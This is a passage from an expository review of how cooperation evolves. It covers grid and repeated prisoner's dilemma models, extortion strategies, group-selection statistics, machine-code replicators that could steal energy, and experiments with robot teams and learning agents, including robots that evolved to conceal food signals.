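### Neighbours on a grid

Agents can also benefit from assortment without recognising each other. In *Necessity and Chance*, May describes a model that he and Martin Nowak published in 1992. Every cell of a square grid holds an agent that always cooperates or always defects. Each agent plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators score 1 each, a defector scores *T* against a cooperator, and all other scores are zero. The highest scorer among a cell's agent and its neighbours then takes over that cell, and all cells update at once.

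Both types can survive because clusters of each can grow. In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator scores 4. Each adjacent defector touches at most two cooperators and so scores at most 2*T*, which means the block grows if *T* is below 2. In a two-by-two block of defectors surrounded by cooperators, each defector touches five cooperators and scores 5*T*. Cooperators away from the block score 9, so the defectors expand if *T* is above 1.8. When *T* is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of both types grow, collide and break up indefinitely. Cooperators hold about 31.8% of the cells in the long run, almost regardless of the starting pattern.

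Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that real agents rarely all act at once. They repeated one of the simulations, starting with a single defector in a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators, but updated at most one cell at a time. Within about a hundred generations every agent defected. When they based updates on out-of-date scores, more cooperation survived, and longer delays increased it further.

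May replies that he and his colleagues have since tested continuous updating, irregularly spaced agents and contests partly decided by chance. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of *T*. The objection therefore undermines the 31.8% figure and the elaborate patterns more than the basic idea. Whether cooperation survives in a particular grid still depends on the timing of updates and the size of *T*. The failure of random donations in Avida also gives reason not to assume that neighbours will evolve to help each other.

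### Repeated play

If the same two agents meet many times, each can make its help depend on the other's past behaviour. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. The best-known example is the strategy tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move.

Suppose that a game lasts *n* rounds on average, with the same payoffs as before. Two agents playing tit for tat earn 2*n* each. An agent that always defects earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. If almost everyone plays tit for tat, defectors therefore do worse when *n* is greater than 1.5. But if almost everyone defects, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each partner. Cooperation can therefore be stable once it is common, but tit for tat spreads only when its share exceeds 1/(2*n* − 2), which is about 5.6% for games of ten rounds.

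In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used evolution to search for strategies. He had previously run two tournaments between computer programs, and tit for tat had won both. Eight of the entries in the second tournament were enough to predict how well a strategy would do against the whole field, so he used those eight as the opponents. Each evolving strategy had 70 genes. Sixty-four specified its move after each possible sequence of the previous three rounds, and six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. Each population started with 20 random strategies and evolved for 50 generations, and each game lasted 151 moves.

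In most of the 40 runs, evolution produced strategies that did about as well as tit for tat and made the same choice as it 95% of the time. But in 11 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit for tat. These strategies defected on the first move, used the response to identify an opponent they could exploit, and then established cooperation with most of the others. They succeeded partly because the opponents never changed. Axelrod points out that if the opponents had evolved too, these strategies would have made their victims rare and so lost the source of their success.

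He also ran ten populations whose members played only each other. Cooperation declined at first because few of the random strategies rewarded it. After 10 or 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, because they did well together and defectors could not exploit them for long. The populations were tiny, so chance may have helped reciprocators reach the numbers they needed. Each strategy was also just a list of 70 fixed responses, far simpler than the prompts that language-model agents can inherit.

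Reciprocity requires memory as well as repeated encounters. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports an experiment with populations of 100 robots without memory. In all ten runs with randomly chosen partners, the robots evolved to avoid helping. When each robot's partner was its own clone, however, helping became common.

### Extortion and generosity

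In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma give one player surprising control over both players' scores. Some set the opponent's average score whatever the opponent does. Others are extortionate, meaning that an opponent can improve its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more. Press and Dyson thought that such strategies would dominate opponents that adapt, including by evolving.

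*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows why extortionate strategies usually fail in populations. In the game it uses, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, who gets nothing. An extortioner that keeps its earnings above 1 at three times its opponent's can earn an average of 3.73 per round against an unconditional cooperator, which earns 1.91. But two extortioners end up defecting and earn 1 each. A rare cooperator in a population of extortioners therefore earns more than they do overall, even though it earns less than its opponent in every match.

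A strategy that sets its opponent's score has a similar weakness, because it imposes the same score on copies of itself. One such strategy holds every opponent to a score of 2. It earns 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. But win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself, and under the replicator equation it drives the other strategy to extinction from any starting mixture.

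Adami and Hintze found exceptions. Their example strategy can displace unconditional cooperators and even one fairly generous conditional cooperator. But in simulations of 1,024 agents with mutation, it evolved into that generous strategy. Agents could also cooperate with their own type and use the controlling strategy on everyone else. If they recognised each other reliably, these agents would displace constant defectors once they made up more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

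In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 agents each with extortionate strategies and restricted evolution to the family of strategies that Press and Dyson had described. The populations moved towards generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. A generous player never outscores its opponent, but it does very well against other generous players. When strategies could evolve more freely, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

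Very small populations are an exception. With only two agents, neither meets its own type, so outscoring the other is enough to win. The analysis also assumes infinitely many rounds, which give generous players time to recover the losses they take when exploited. They may not recover them in short games.

### Reputation

Agents that never meet twice can still reward cooperation if they know how their partners have treated others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Hauert describes models in which each agent has an image score that summarises its past actions, so others can help only those with high scores.

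Suppose agents help everyone except known defectors, and they know a partner's record with probability *q*. If nearly everyone follows this rule, each follower earns 3 − 1 = 2. A rare defector receives help only from partners who don't know its record, so it earns 3(1 − *q*). The defector earns less than a follower when *q* exceeds one third, or *c/b* in general.

Records must also be accurate and hard to escape. A simple image score falls whenever an agent refuses to help, even if it refused a defector, so agents that enforce cooperation by refusing to help defectors can damage their own reputations. Software agents may be able to escape a bad record by copying themselves under a new name.

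### The timing of replication

These calculations all assume that the payoff from an encounter affects who reproduces. Jha and colleagues used a simplified model of their machine-code programs to test what happens without that assumption. Agents met at random, had no memory and kept their energy from one encounter to the next. In each encounter, the agent with more energy was more likely to copy itself over its partner. Two cooperators each gained 2 units of energy, and two defectors each lost 0.5. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained 3.5 and the cooperator lost 2.

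Defectors took over when energy after the game determined who replicated. When energy before the game was used instead, cooperators took over, because the gains from exploiting a partner came too late to affect who replicated. Cooperators also took over when replication happened before the game. Partners still met at random, but a copy of one had replaced the other by the time they played, so cooperators played only cooperators, which has the same effect as an *r* of 1.

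## Can cooperation or group-level order arise without interdependence?

In the simplified model from Jha and colleagues, cooperators could take over even though agents met at random and had no memory. The agents were still closely linked, because each one's energy, and so its chance of replicating, depended on what its partner did. The model therefore doesn't show that cooperation can evolve among independent agents.

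### Three ways to make agents independent

The most thorough way to remove interdependence is to stop agents from affecting each other's reproduction. Cooperation then becomes impossible because no agent can help another reproduce, and defection becomes impossible too. Lewontin's example of two bacterial strains in surplus broth is close to this condition. Populations of fixed size never quite reach it, because each new copy takes a place that another agent's copy could have had.

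An experimenter can instead allow agents to affect each other but give them no stake in each other's success. An agent has a stake in another if it does better when the other does better. In 2005 Gilbert Roberts expressed this as a rule, which Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, describe as a generalisation of Hamilton's rule. Helping pays when

*sb > c*

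where *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost as before, and *s* is the helper's stake, or how much it gains for each unit the recipient gains. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, a stake of 0.5 returns 1.5 to the helper, which leaves it 0.5 better off. A stake of 0.2 returns only 0.6, so helping does not pay.

Relatives have a stake in each other because they share genes, but a stake can have other sources. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives the example of organisms that live in the shade of a tree and so benefit from keeping it alive. The tree grows leaves only to feed itself and never responds to their help, so this is not reciprocity. The stake is also one-way, because the tree does not need the organisms.

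A small stake in the recipient may be enough to make giving worthwhile when the recipient's need is great. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, rewrites the rule for this case. If a gift is worth ten times as much to the recipient as to the giver, the giver gains overall whenever its stake exceeds 0.1. A stake can also be negative, as it is between competitors. With a stake of −0.5, an agent that gives up 1 to make a rival lose 3 gets 1.5 back, so spite leaves it 0.5 better off.

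The third way is to pair agents at random and give them no memory. This removes the assortment, reciprocity and reputation that usually protect cooperators, but agents can still help and harm each other.

The word "interdependence" can refer to different relationships. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes, and counts competitors as negatively interdependent. Barclay's team note that some researchers use the word whenever two individuals affect each other, while others use it only when one's well-being affects the other's. Strangers in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are interdependent only in the broad sense, because neither has a stake in how the other fares afterwards.

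### Groups as sums of their members

Groups can differ in success even when their members have no effect on each other. In 1966 the biologist George Williams contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer, as Bourrat recounts in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* (2016). A herd may do well simply because each deer runs fast. Williams regarded such a herd's speed as a fortuitous benefit to the group, not a group adaptation. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls effects like this cross-level by-products, because differences between individuals produce differences between groups. Any differences in success between groups of Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents would also be by-products, since the agents never interacted.

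A by-product of individual selection can look statistically like group selection. Suppose two groups have ten agents each, with eight fast copiers in group A and two in group B. A fast copier leaves two copies and any other agent leaves one, whatever its neighbours do. Group A leaves 18 copies and group B leaves 12, and fast copiers increase from half the population to two thirds.

The Price equation has a version for groups. Let *Z* be the share of fast copiers in a group and *W* the group's mean fitness. When copying is perfect and the groups are the same size,

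*z̄′ − z̄ = [Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within groups] / w̄*

The first term is supposed to measure selection between groups and the second selection within them. Here the groups' shares of fast copiers are 0.8 and 0.2, and their mean fitnesses are 1.8 and 1.2. Each figure differs from its average by 0.3, so the covariance between groups is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The covariance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The between-group term is therefore 36% of the total of 0.25.

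The groups have no effect on their members, so the 36% depends only on how the fast copiers happen to be distributed across the groups. The between-group term would be zero if each group had five fast copiers and 100% if one group had all ten. In every case, fast copiers would increase from half to two thirds of the population.

Contextual analysis, a method that biologists borrowed from the social sciences, avoids this mistake. It treats the make-up of an agent's group as if it were a second trait of the agent and estimates the effect of each trait while holding the other constant:

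*w = a + β₁z + β₂Z*

In the example, being a fast copier adds 1 to an agent's fitness in either group, so *β₁* is 1 and *β₂* is 0. The method therefore attributes all selection to the agents' own type and none to their groups.

### When contextual analysis goes wrong

Now suppose each group has room for exactly 15 copies, and fast copiers compete better for the space. In group A, where competition is stiffer, a fast copier leaves 1.7 copies and any other agent leaves 0.7. In group B, the figures are 2.3 and 1.3. Biologists call this soft selection. Both groups are equally productive, so most researchers agree there is no selection between them, and the Price equation gives zero, as it should. But contextual analysis gives a negative group effect, because an agent does worse when its neighbours are fast copiers.

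In a third case, which involves real cooperation, cooperators replace the fast copiers and every agent leaves two copies plus its payoff. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce a benefit of 3, which the ten members of its group share equally. The table compares the three cases, using figures not yet divided by mean fitness.

| | Agents copy independently | Each group leaves 15 copies | Cooperators benefit their group |
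|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation: between groups | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Price equation: within groups | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Contextual analysis: own type | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Contextual analysis: group make-up | 0 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Total selection | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

In the third case, both methods show group selection favouring cooperation and individual selection opposing it, but they give different amounts. Cooperation spreads slightly because cooperators are concentrated in one group. On average, a cooperator is in a group where 68% of members cooperate, counting itself, and a defector is in one where 32% do. The difference, 0.36, serves as *r* in Hamilton's rule, and multiplying it by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, just above the cost of 1. The same difference produces the 36% in the first case. The distribution of the two types is equally uneven in both cases, but this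 affects the outcome only when agents affect each other.

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) traces the disagreement between contextual analysis and the Price equation to different causal assumptions. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait has the same direct effect on its bearer in every group. The Price equation, read causally, assumes that the trait determines how well its bearer competes with other members of the same group. Either assumption can hold, so the right method depends on the case.

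Fitness figures alone may not be enough to tell which assumption is true. In an example from Okasha, a gene comes in two versions, A and B, and each organism carries two copies of the gene, which can be thought of as a group. An AA organism produces four gametes (eggs or sperm), an AB organism produces three, and a BB organism produces two. Two of the AB organism's three gametes carry A. Every A therefore leaves two copies and every B leaves one, whatever its partner.

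These figures are the same as for the fast copiers, and contextual analysis again finds no group effect. But this time the organisms do differ in how many gametes they produce, and A takes more than its fair share in mixed organisms. The unequal division happens to offset the difference in gamete production and so hides it. Intervening to make the division fair would expose the difference, because an A would then leave two copies when paired with another A but only 1.5 when paired with a B.

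Studies of water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams, face the same difficulty. Aggressive males mate more often, but females tend to leave pools where males are aggressive. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used contextual analysis because the Price equation can count by-products as group selection. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* suggests that the Price approach may suit water striders better if males in a pool compete for a limited number of females. Researchers could test this by fixing the number of females and changing only the aggressiveness of a male's rivals. If he then mated less often, competition within the pool would be part of the explanation.

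Bourrat is less willing to accept the Price equation even under soft selection. He argues that it gives the right answer for the wrong reason, since it cannot generally detect by-products. He also rejects contextual analysis under soft selection and prefers the hierarchical linear model, a related method from the social sciences. But all sides agree that when nothing about a group affects its members, which is the case that matters most for independent agents, a successful group is only a collection of successful individuals.

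### Groups that reproduce before their members cooperate

Natural selection can act on groups as units only if the groups vary, reproduce and pass on their properties. It is hard to see how they could do this before their members had evolved to work together. Selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it requires groups that already reproduce.

In 2020, Black, Bourrat and Rainey proposed ecological scaffolding, in which the environment divides a population into groups and makes the groups reproduce, even if the members have no evolved means of doing so. In their model, as summarised in *Individuality Through Ecology*, cells grow on patches with limited food and die when it runs out. From time to time, some cells disperse and colonise empty patches. A patch with more living cells at that moment founds more new patches.

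The timing of dispersal can then reverse the direction of selection. Suppose one cell founds each patch and the food lasts until there are about 1,000 cells, after which half the cells die every hour. A fast line doubles every hour and a slow line every two hours. After 10 hours, a fast patch has 1,024 cells and a slow patch has 32, so early dispersal favours fast growth. After 20 hours, the fast patch has one cell left and the slow patch has 1,024. Late dispersal therefore favours restraint, even though fast cells would outnumber slow ones in any patch that contained both.

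The cells in this model are not independent, even though they have not evolved any behaviour towards each other. They eat from the same supply, so a cell that grows quickly shortens its neighbours' lives. They are also close relatives, because a single cell founded the patch. The scaffold provides a shared fate and almost complete assortment.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how group-level order might arise among bacteria in a pond. The bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there by growing in mats around reeds. Each mat starts from a single cell and eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. Cells from a surviving mat then colonise the empty reed, so one mat has in effect produced another. A line of cells that grows slowly but makes more of the glue holding its mat together may spread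 to more reeds in the long run.

Rainey also reports a laboratory experiment in which the scaffold was 60 wells of a plastic plate. Each well began with equal numbers of two kinds of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded the 30 communities that were furthest from yellow. They founded the next 60 communities with two samples of about 100 cells from each of the remaining 30.

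Green cells grew faster than red ones. In a control where the experimenters chose communities at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they selected for yellow communities instead, mixed communities survived. No individual cell was yellow, and neither kind had evolved an interaction with the other that kept the mixture even.

This experiment is clear evidence that a group property can persist without cooperation between the group's members, but not that it can persist without interdependence. The experimenters' rule linked the two colours, because a red cell's descendants could survive only if its well also contained enough green cells. In the terms used for AI systems, this is a breeder scenario, and the yellow communities would soon have disappeared if the experimenters had stopped selecting them.

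The communities also did not reliably inherit their parents' colour. Even if a parent community is exactly half red, the red share in a random sample of 100 cells typically differs from half by about five percentage points. The faster growth of green cells then shifts the mixture further. Rainey expects continued selection to favour mutants that interact in ways that keep the mixture steady, which would be a step towards an integrated group.

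### Programs that could steal energy

In the main machine-code experiments by Jha and colleagues, no breeder chose between groups. The experiments began with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes that a simulated Z80 processor could run. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and met a partner. In the well-mixed version, the system chose partners at random from the whole population.

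As in the BFF experiments, the system joined each pair, ran the code and split the pair again, so a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner. Here the pair formed a loop of 64 bytes, and each program had its own processor, which could read and change any part of the loop. Each operation used one unit of energy, and a program's chance of executing the next operation was proportional to its share of the pair's energy. Programs could save up to 255 units of energy between rounds, but they had no memory of earlier partners.

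Programs could also evolve to use an instruction that took energy from the partner. The program that used it received 80% of what the partner lost, and the rest vanished.

The researchers could write a replicator by hand in 11 bytes, so they set the energy needed to make a copy at 11 units. A program that receives 24 units and uses 11 has 13 left. If it also steals 16 units, it gains 12.8 and its partner loses 16. The table shows the change in energy for the program named in each row.

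| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Stealing leaves a program 12.8 units better off whatever its partner does, but both end up with less if both steal than if neither does. The standard calculation predicts that programs that steal will take over a well-mixed population without memory.

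Working replicators emerged from the random bytes, and stealing remained rare throughout six million rounds. This was true for a range of theft sizes and also when programs could set the size themselves.

### Why thieves stayed rare

The payoffs are in energy, and more energy does not guarantee more copies. Jha and colleagues argue that stealing wastes energy the pair needs to finish copying. Suppose a program steals every time it copies a byte. Each step then uses 1 unit of the pair's energy for the operation and wastes 20% of the amount stolen. Two programs with no saved energy have 48 units between them. Over 11 steps, thefts of 16 units would use 46.2. Thefts of 32 would need 81.4, so the pair would run out before the thief finished copying itself. The pair has enough energy for all 11 steps only if each theft is no more than about 16.8 units.

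Programs that do not steal can also build up savings when they meet each other. In later encounters they run faster than poorer partners and are more likely to finish copying first.

In one recorded encounter, a thief lost even after it had pulled ahead. It began with 157 units of energy, and its partner, a program that did not steal, began with 200. The thief had two theft instructions in a loop. It used each once and took the lead, but its partner had meanwhile overwritten the first. When the thief looped back, the altered code sent it to an instruction that made it stop. Its partner then copied itself over the rest.

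Mutation was another possible explanation, because the theft instruction was two bytes long and random changes might have broken it faster than selection could spread it. Jha and colleagues tested this by switching mutation off. They added working replicators to 1% of a population of random programs and, independently, the theft instruction to 1%. After a million rounds, thieves made up less than 20% of the population, whether partners were random or neighbours. Thieves did much worse with thefts of 32 than with thefts of 16, as expected from the starvation calculation.

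The test makes it unlikely that mutation bias explains the result, although thieves did not die out. They also began as a minority, so the test shows only that they could not take over, not whether non-thieves could recover if thieves were already common. Jha and colleagues conjecture that non-thieves could recover because a line of them saves 13 units each time it meets its own kind, and so would reach the maximum of 255 after 18 such encounters. But when partners are random and non-thieves are rare, a line is unlikely to have many of those encounters.

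Further experiments suggest that waste wasn't the only thing keeping thieves rare. The researchers shortened the theft instruction to one byte, making it easier to evolve and harder to break, and varied how much of the stolen energy the thief received. Thieves averaged 21% of the population when they received a quarter of what they took, and 20% when they received 95%. If waste alone kept them rare, they should have become more common as stealing became more efficient.

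The share of thieves also varied irregularly with the size of the theft. Thieves averaged 11% of the population with thefts of 4 units, 31% with 16, 8% with 24 and 30% with 64. By the starvation calculation, thefts of 64 should have prevented copying at three of the four efficiencies tested. One likely reason they did not is that the calculation assumes programs have no reserves. Two programs with full reserves have 510 units together, enough to sustain a lot of wasteful stealing.

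Jha and colleagues conclude that waste suppresses stealing only when replication can itself evolve. They supported this with the simplified model in which fixed timing rules had produced opposite outcomes. This time, each of 1,000 agents inherited a strategy and a rule for when to replicate. Cooperators took over when mutual defection lowered a pair's energy or left it unchanged. When mutual defection raised the pair's energy, cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population.

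The simplified model shows that the explanation could work, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in the machine code, where replication had no separate stages to put in order. Jha and colleagues list one open question as what would lead programs to evolve the kind of replication that favours defectors.

### Where random partners were not enough

The well-mixed populations did well only when every program received the same amount of energy. Jha and colleagues also ran a version in which a program's energy supply depended on its position on a grid. With random partners, populations continued to consist of simple replicators with little energy. When programs could meet only their four nearest neighbours, efficient replicators evolved in the rich areas and later spread to the poor ones. The two kinds of population differed greatly in both energy and complexity.

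Neighbours on a grid are often copies of each other, and random pairing removes this assortment. The comparison is of how well the populations did, not how much they stole, but it still limits the main result. Independence from assortment held in a world where the energy supply was even and reliable, which is unusually favourable.

Local partners also helped cooperation when programs had to earn energy by doing arithmetic. Each program could work alone by adding a fixed number to its own input, or solve a joint problem by adding its input to its partner's. Each earned 144 units if both solved the joint problem and 120 if both worked alone. If only one solved the joint problem, it earned 48 and its partner earned 168. Although this is another prisoner's dilemma, programs came to favour the joint problem over the safer solo one. They solved it significantly more often when they met neighbours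 than when they met random partners. Joint solutions became much rarer in a harder version, where programs had to find their own way to share their inputs.

### What still tied the programs together

Jha and colleagues removed memory from all these experiments and assortative pairing from some. Programs still affected each other unusually strongly. A partner's energy determined how often a program could act, a theft could leave both without enough energy to copy, and either program could rewrite the other. By Aktipis and colleagues' definition, the two were highly interdependent during an encounter.

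A program may also have had a stake in its partner's energy. In the researchers' formal model, a copy inherits whatever energy remains in the half of the loop it takes over, so a program that steals from its partner and then replaces it leaves less energy for its own copy. Suppose a program replaces its partner with probability *q*. By not stealing 16 units, it gives up 12.8 but leaves an expected 16*q* for its copy. The program and its copy can then expect more energy in total if *q* is above 0.8. This is Roberts's rule with a benefit of 16, a cost of 12.8 and a stake of *q*.

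The calculation assumes that energy is worth as much to the copy as to the original, and it leaves out the advantage that stolen energy gives in copying first. It also predicts more stealing as theft becomes more efficient, because the required *q* rises with the share of the stolen energy that the thief keeps. Jha and colleagues found no such trend. So the stake probably existed, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason thieves stayed rare.

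Random pairing did not remove all assortment either, because a program that overwrites its partner spends the rest of the encounter with a copy of itself. A program that copied itself early would show any later restraint toward its own copy, much as cooperators in the simplified model cooperated with their own kind when replication came before the game.

"Cooperation" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. A program counts as cooperative if it replicates without stealing, even though it replicates by destroying its partner's code. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation does not mean harmlessness. Not stealing fits the usual definition in one respect, because a program gives up 12.8 units and leaves its partner with 16 more. But the partner benefits only if it survives the encounter. Waibel's robots, by contrast, gave food rewards to others that remained alive to use them.

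Whether programs evolved even this limited restraint depended on how the energy supply worked. In separate experiments with neighbouring partners, Jha and colleagues added an instruction for giving energy away and stopped the free supply to any program with more than 128 units. Losing energy could then be useful, because a program that fell below the limit became eligible for more. Stealing spread through a large part of the population in a version where each theft took 16 units, while sharing did so in a version that deducted energy for operations differently.

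That change in charging also affected whether programs came to depend on each other. Normally each program was charged for the operations its own processor carried out. When the researchers disabled stealing and charged each operation to the program whose memory it used, some programs evolved to shift the charge for copying to their partners. A program's processor moved into its partner's half of the loop and wrote from there back onto its own half. These programs could not replicate alone, and they persisted almost only where partners were neighbours. Programs that had evolved under the normal charging rule could copy themselves without such help, and they spread in every setting the researchers tested.

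All of these programs could read and rewrite their partners completely. Jha and colleagues compare this to AI agents that share prompts and tools, but point out that many systems restrict access to an agent's internal state. They propose testing the range between shared and private memory. At the private end, programs also could not touch each other's energy, so they could not steal it and selection would have no restraint to favour.

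## What changes when whole groups are selected?

Agents that cannot affect one another can still survive or disappear together if a breeder copies or discards them as a team. Breeders often have to choose whether to select this way in evolutionary computation, which uses artificial evolution to solve engineering problems. An engineer who breeds teams of robots, for example, has to decide whether to copy the best robots or the best teams, and whether teammates should be clones.

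### Clones or mixed teams

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried all four combinations in simulation. Teams of ten small wheeled robots had three minutes to push tokens to the white wall of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but a large one needed at least two. The researchers set three tasks:

- With small tokens only, each delivery earned one point for the robot that made it.
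- With large tokens only, each delivery earned one point for all ten teammates, including those that had not helped.
- With both kinds of token, the same rules applied. A robot could get ahead of its teammates only by collecting small tokens, because a large one raised everyone's score equally.

Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, and every combination was run 20 times on every task. The table ranks the teams by final performance.

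| | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, selecting robots | Joint second | Joint best | Joint best |
| Clones, selecting teams | Joint second | Joint best | Joint best |
| Mixed teams, selecting robots | Best | Worse | Worse, collecting mainly small tokens |
| Mixed teams, selecting teams | Worst | Worse | Worse, collecting mainly large tokens |

When teammates were clones, it made no difference whether selection acted on individual robots or whole teams. A clone that gains at a teammate's expense only moves points from one copy of its genome to another. In terms of Hamilton's rule, relatedness within the team is 1.

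Mixed teams did best on small tokens because their populations contained 1,000 different genomes, compared with 100 in the clone populations. The advantage disappeared when both kinds of population had the same number of genomes and the same number of trials per genome.

Large tokens reversed the ranking, and the best clone teams scored up to 70% more than the mixed ones. Equalising the number of genomes did not close this gap. The researchers then changed the reward, giving five points to each of the two robots that carried a large token and nothing to the others. Selecting individual robots now worked better than selecting mixed teams, but clones still did best. Waibel and colleagues suggest that cooperation was harder to evolve in mixed teams because each robot had to work with nine different partners, which changed every generation.

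In another experiment, which tokens the robots collected depended on who got the points for large ones. Mixed teams evolved for 300 generations on the task with both kinds of token. Selection acted on individual robots, and each carrier of a large token got five points. The robots came to collect mainly large tokens. The researchers then went back to giving every teammate one point for each large token. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, but within 200 generations the robots were collecting mainly small tokens, and team scores had fallen. Selection had again lowered mean fitness, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

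### What team selection costs

Selecting whole teams was inefficient on every task when the teams were mixed. Selection has fewer units to choose from, since 1,000 robots make only 100 teams. A team's result also makes it hard to judge each member's contribution, so a good robot may leave no copies because its team did badly, and a bad one is copied along with the rest of a good team.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens selection. Suppose robots do not affect each other, their scores are fully heritable, and a team's score is the average of its *n* members' scores. If selecting the best robots raises the average score by *R* in one generation, selecting the same fraction of teams raises it by

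*R × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]*

where *r* is relatedness within teams. For ten unrelated robots, this is only 0.32*R*. For ten clones it is the full *R*, because all the differences in the population are then differences between teams. A relatedness of 0.5 would give 0.74*R*.

Waibel and colleagues did not test such intermediate teams, though they note that similar groups in nature can combine genetic diversity with altruism. They recommend clones when it is hard to tell how much cooperation a task requires, and many teams to make up for each having only one genome. They left out tasks that reward specialisation, so their advice does not cover them.

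Selecting whole teams can still be preferable to selecting individuals, even when the selection is weaker, if it favours the right behaviour. On the task with both kinds of token, mixed teams kept collecting large tokens when they were selected as teams, but largely gave them up when their members were selected individually.

### Honest signals and hidden food

The same two choices affect whether robots share information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both emitted red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained points while at the food and lost them while at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Using the light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting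 others to the food could, because only eight robots could feed at once.

Colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the researchers bred from either the best 20% of robots or the best 20% of colonies. They evolved 20 populations under each combination for 500 generations.

When the researchers selected whole colonies of clones, clear signals evolved. In 12 populations, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored higher on average (260) than those that signalled poison (197), yet no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. A mutation that changed only the signal or only the response would have made communication fail.

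Useful signals also evolved among clones selected individually and among unrelated robots selected as colonies. But in the populations that signalled poison, robots lit up only 18% to 24% of the time when they detected it, compared with 82% in colonies of clones selected as a whole. Four of the populations with weak poison signals later switched to signalling food, probably because they lost less by abandoning the old signal.

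Colonies of unrelated robots selected individually foraged worse with lights than control colonies did without them. The robots tended to light up away from the food, but in 17 of the 20 populations they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved first, because early robots flashed at random and successful ones gathered at the food, making blue light brightest there. Lighting up elsewhere could then draw competitors away from the food, which they call deceptive signalling.

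Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this last case more closely. They first forced every robot to light up at random, half the time on average. As the robots got better at finding food, blue light became a good guide to its location, and the robots evolved to approach the light. When the researchers let light emission evolve too, the information it carried about food peaked at generation 16 and then fell steeply. Robots became less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or elsewhere.

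The information never disappeared completely, however. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As blue light became a poorer guide to food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. Eventually selection was too weak to remove new mutations that restored the light. The measured correlation between attraction and selection fits this explanation but is weak, averaging 0.13 across the 20 populations and reaching significance in 11 of them.

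Weak selection also left a lot of variation. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light.

Much of this behaviour seems better described as concealment than deception. Robots emitted less light near the food, but so many gathered there that their remaining light was still a useful guide to it. When the researchers cut mutation and recombination a hundredfold halfway through, light emission near the food fell by a third. The information the light provided did not fall, because more robots were now at the food.

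### A shared reward for learning agents

Some parts of an agent can also evolve by individual selection while others evolve by group selection. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried this with agents that learned two games by reinforcement learning. In both, five agents at a time collected apples on a grid. In Harvest, apples grew back more slowly when few remained nearby and not at all when none did, so greedy picking ruined the orchard. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earned no reward.

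Each agent learned from its own score in the game plus a reward computed by a small neural network. The network took in the recent scores of all five players, with a score counting half as much after about 27 steps, so an agent could, for example, be rewarded when others collected apples. Agents learned how to act during their lifetimes, while the weights of the reward networks evolved.

Without the additional reward, agents scored a total of zero in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own evolving reward network made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest when partners were random. The networks tended to evolve to be selfish.

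Agents performed much better when the system grouped them by how cooperatively they had recently behaved, so that cooperators played with cooperators. But this worked only if the agents also had reward networks and the system had an accurate measure of cooperation.

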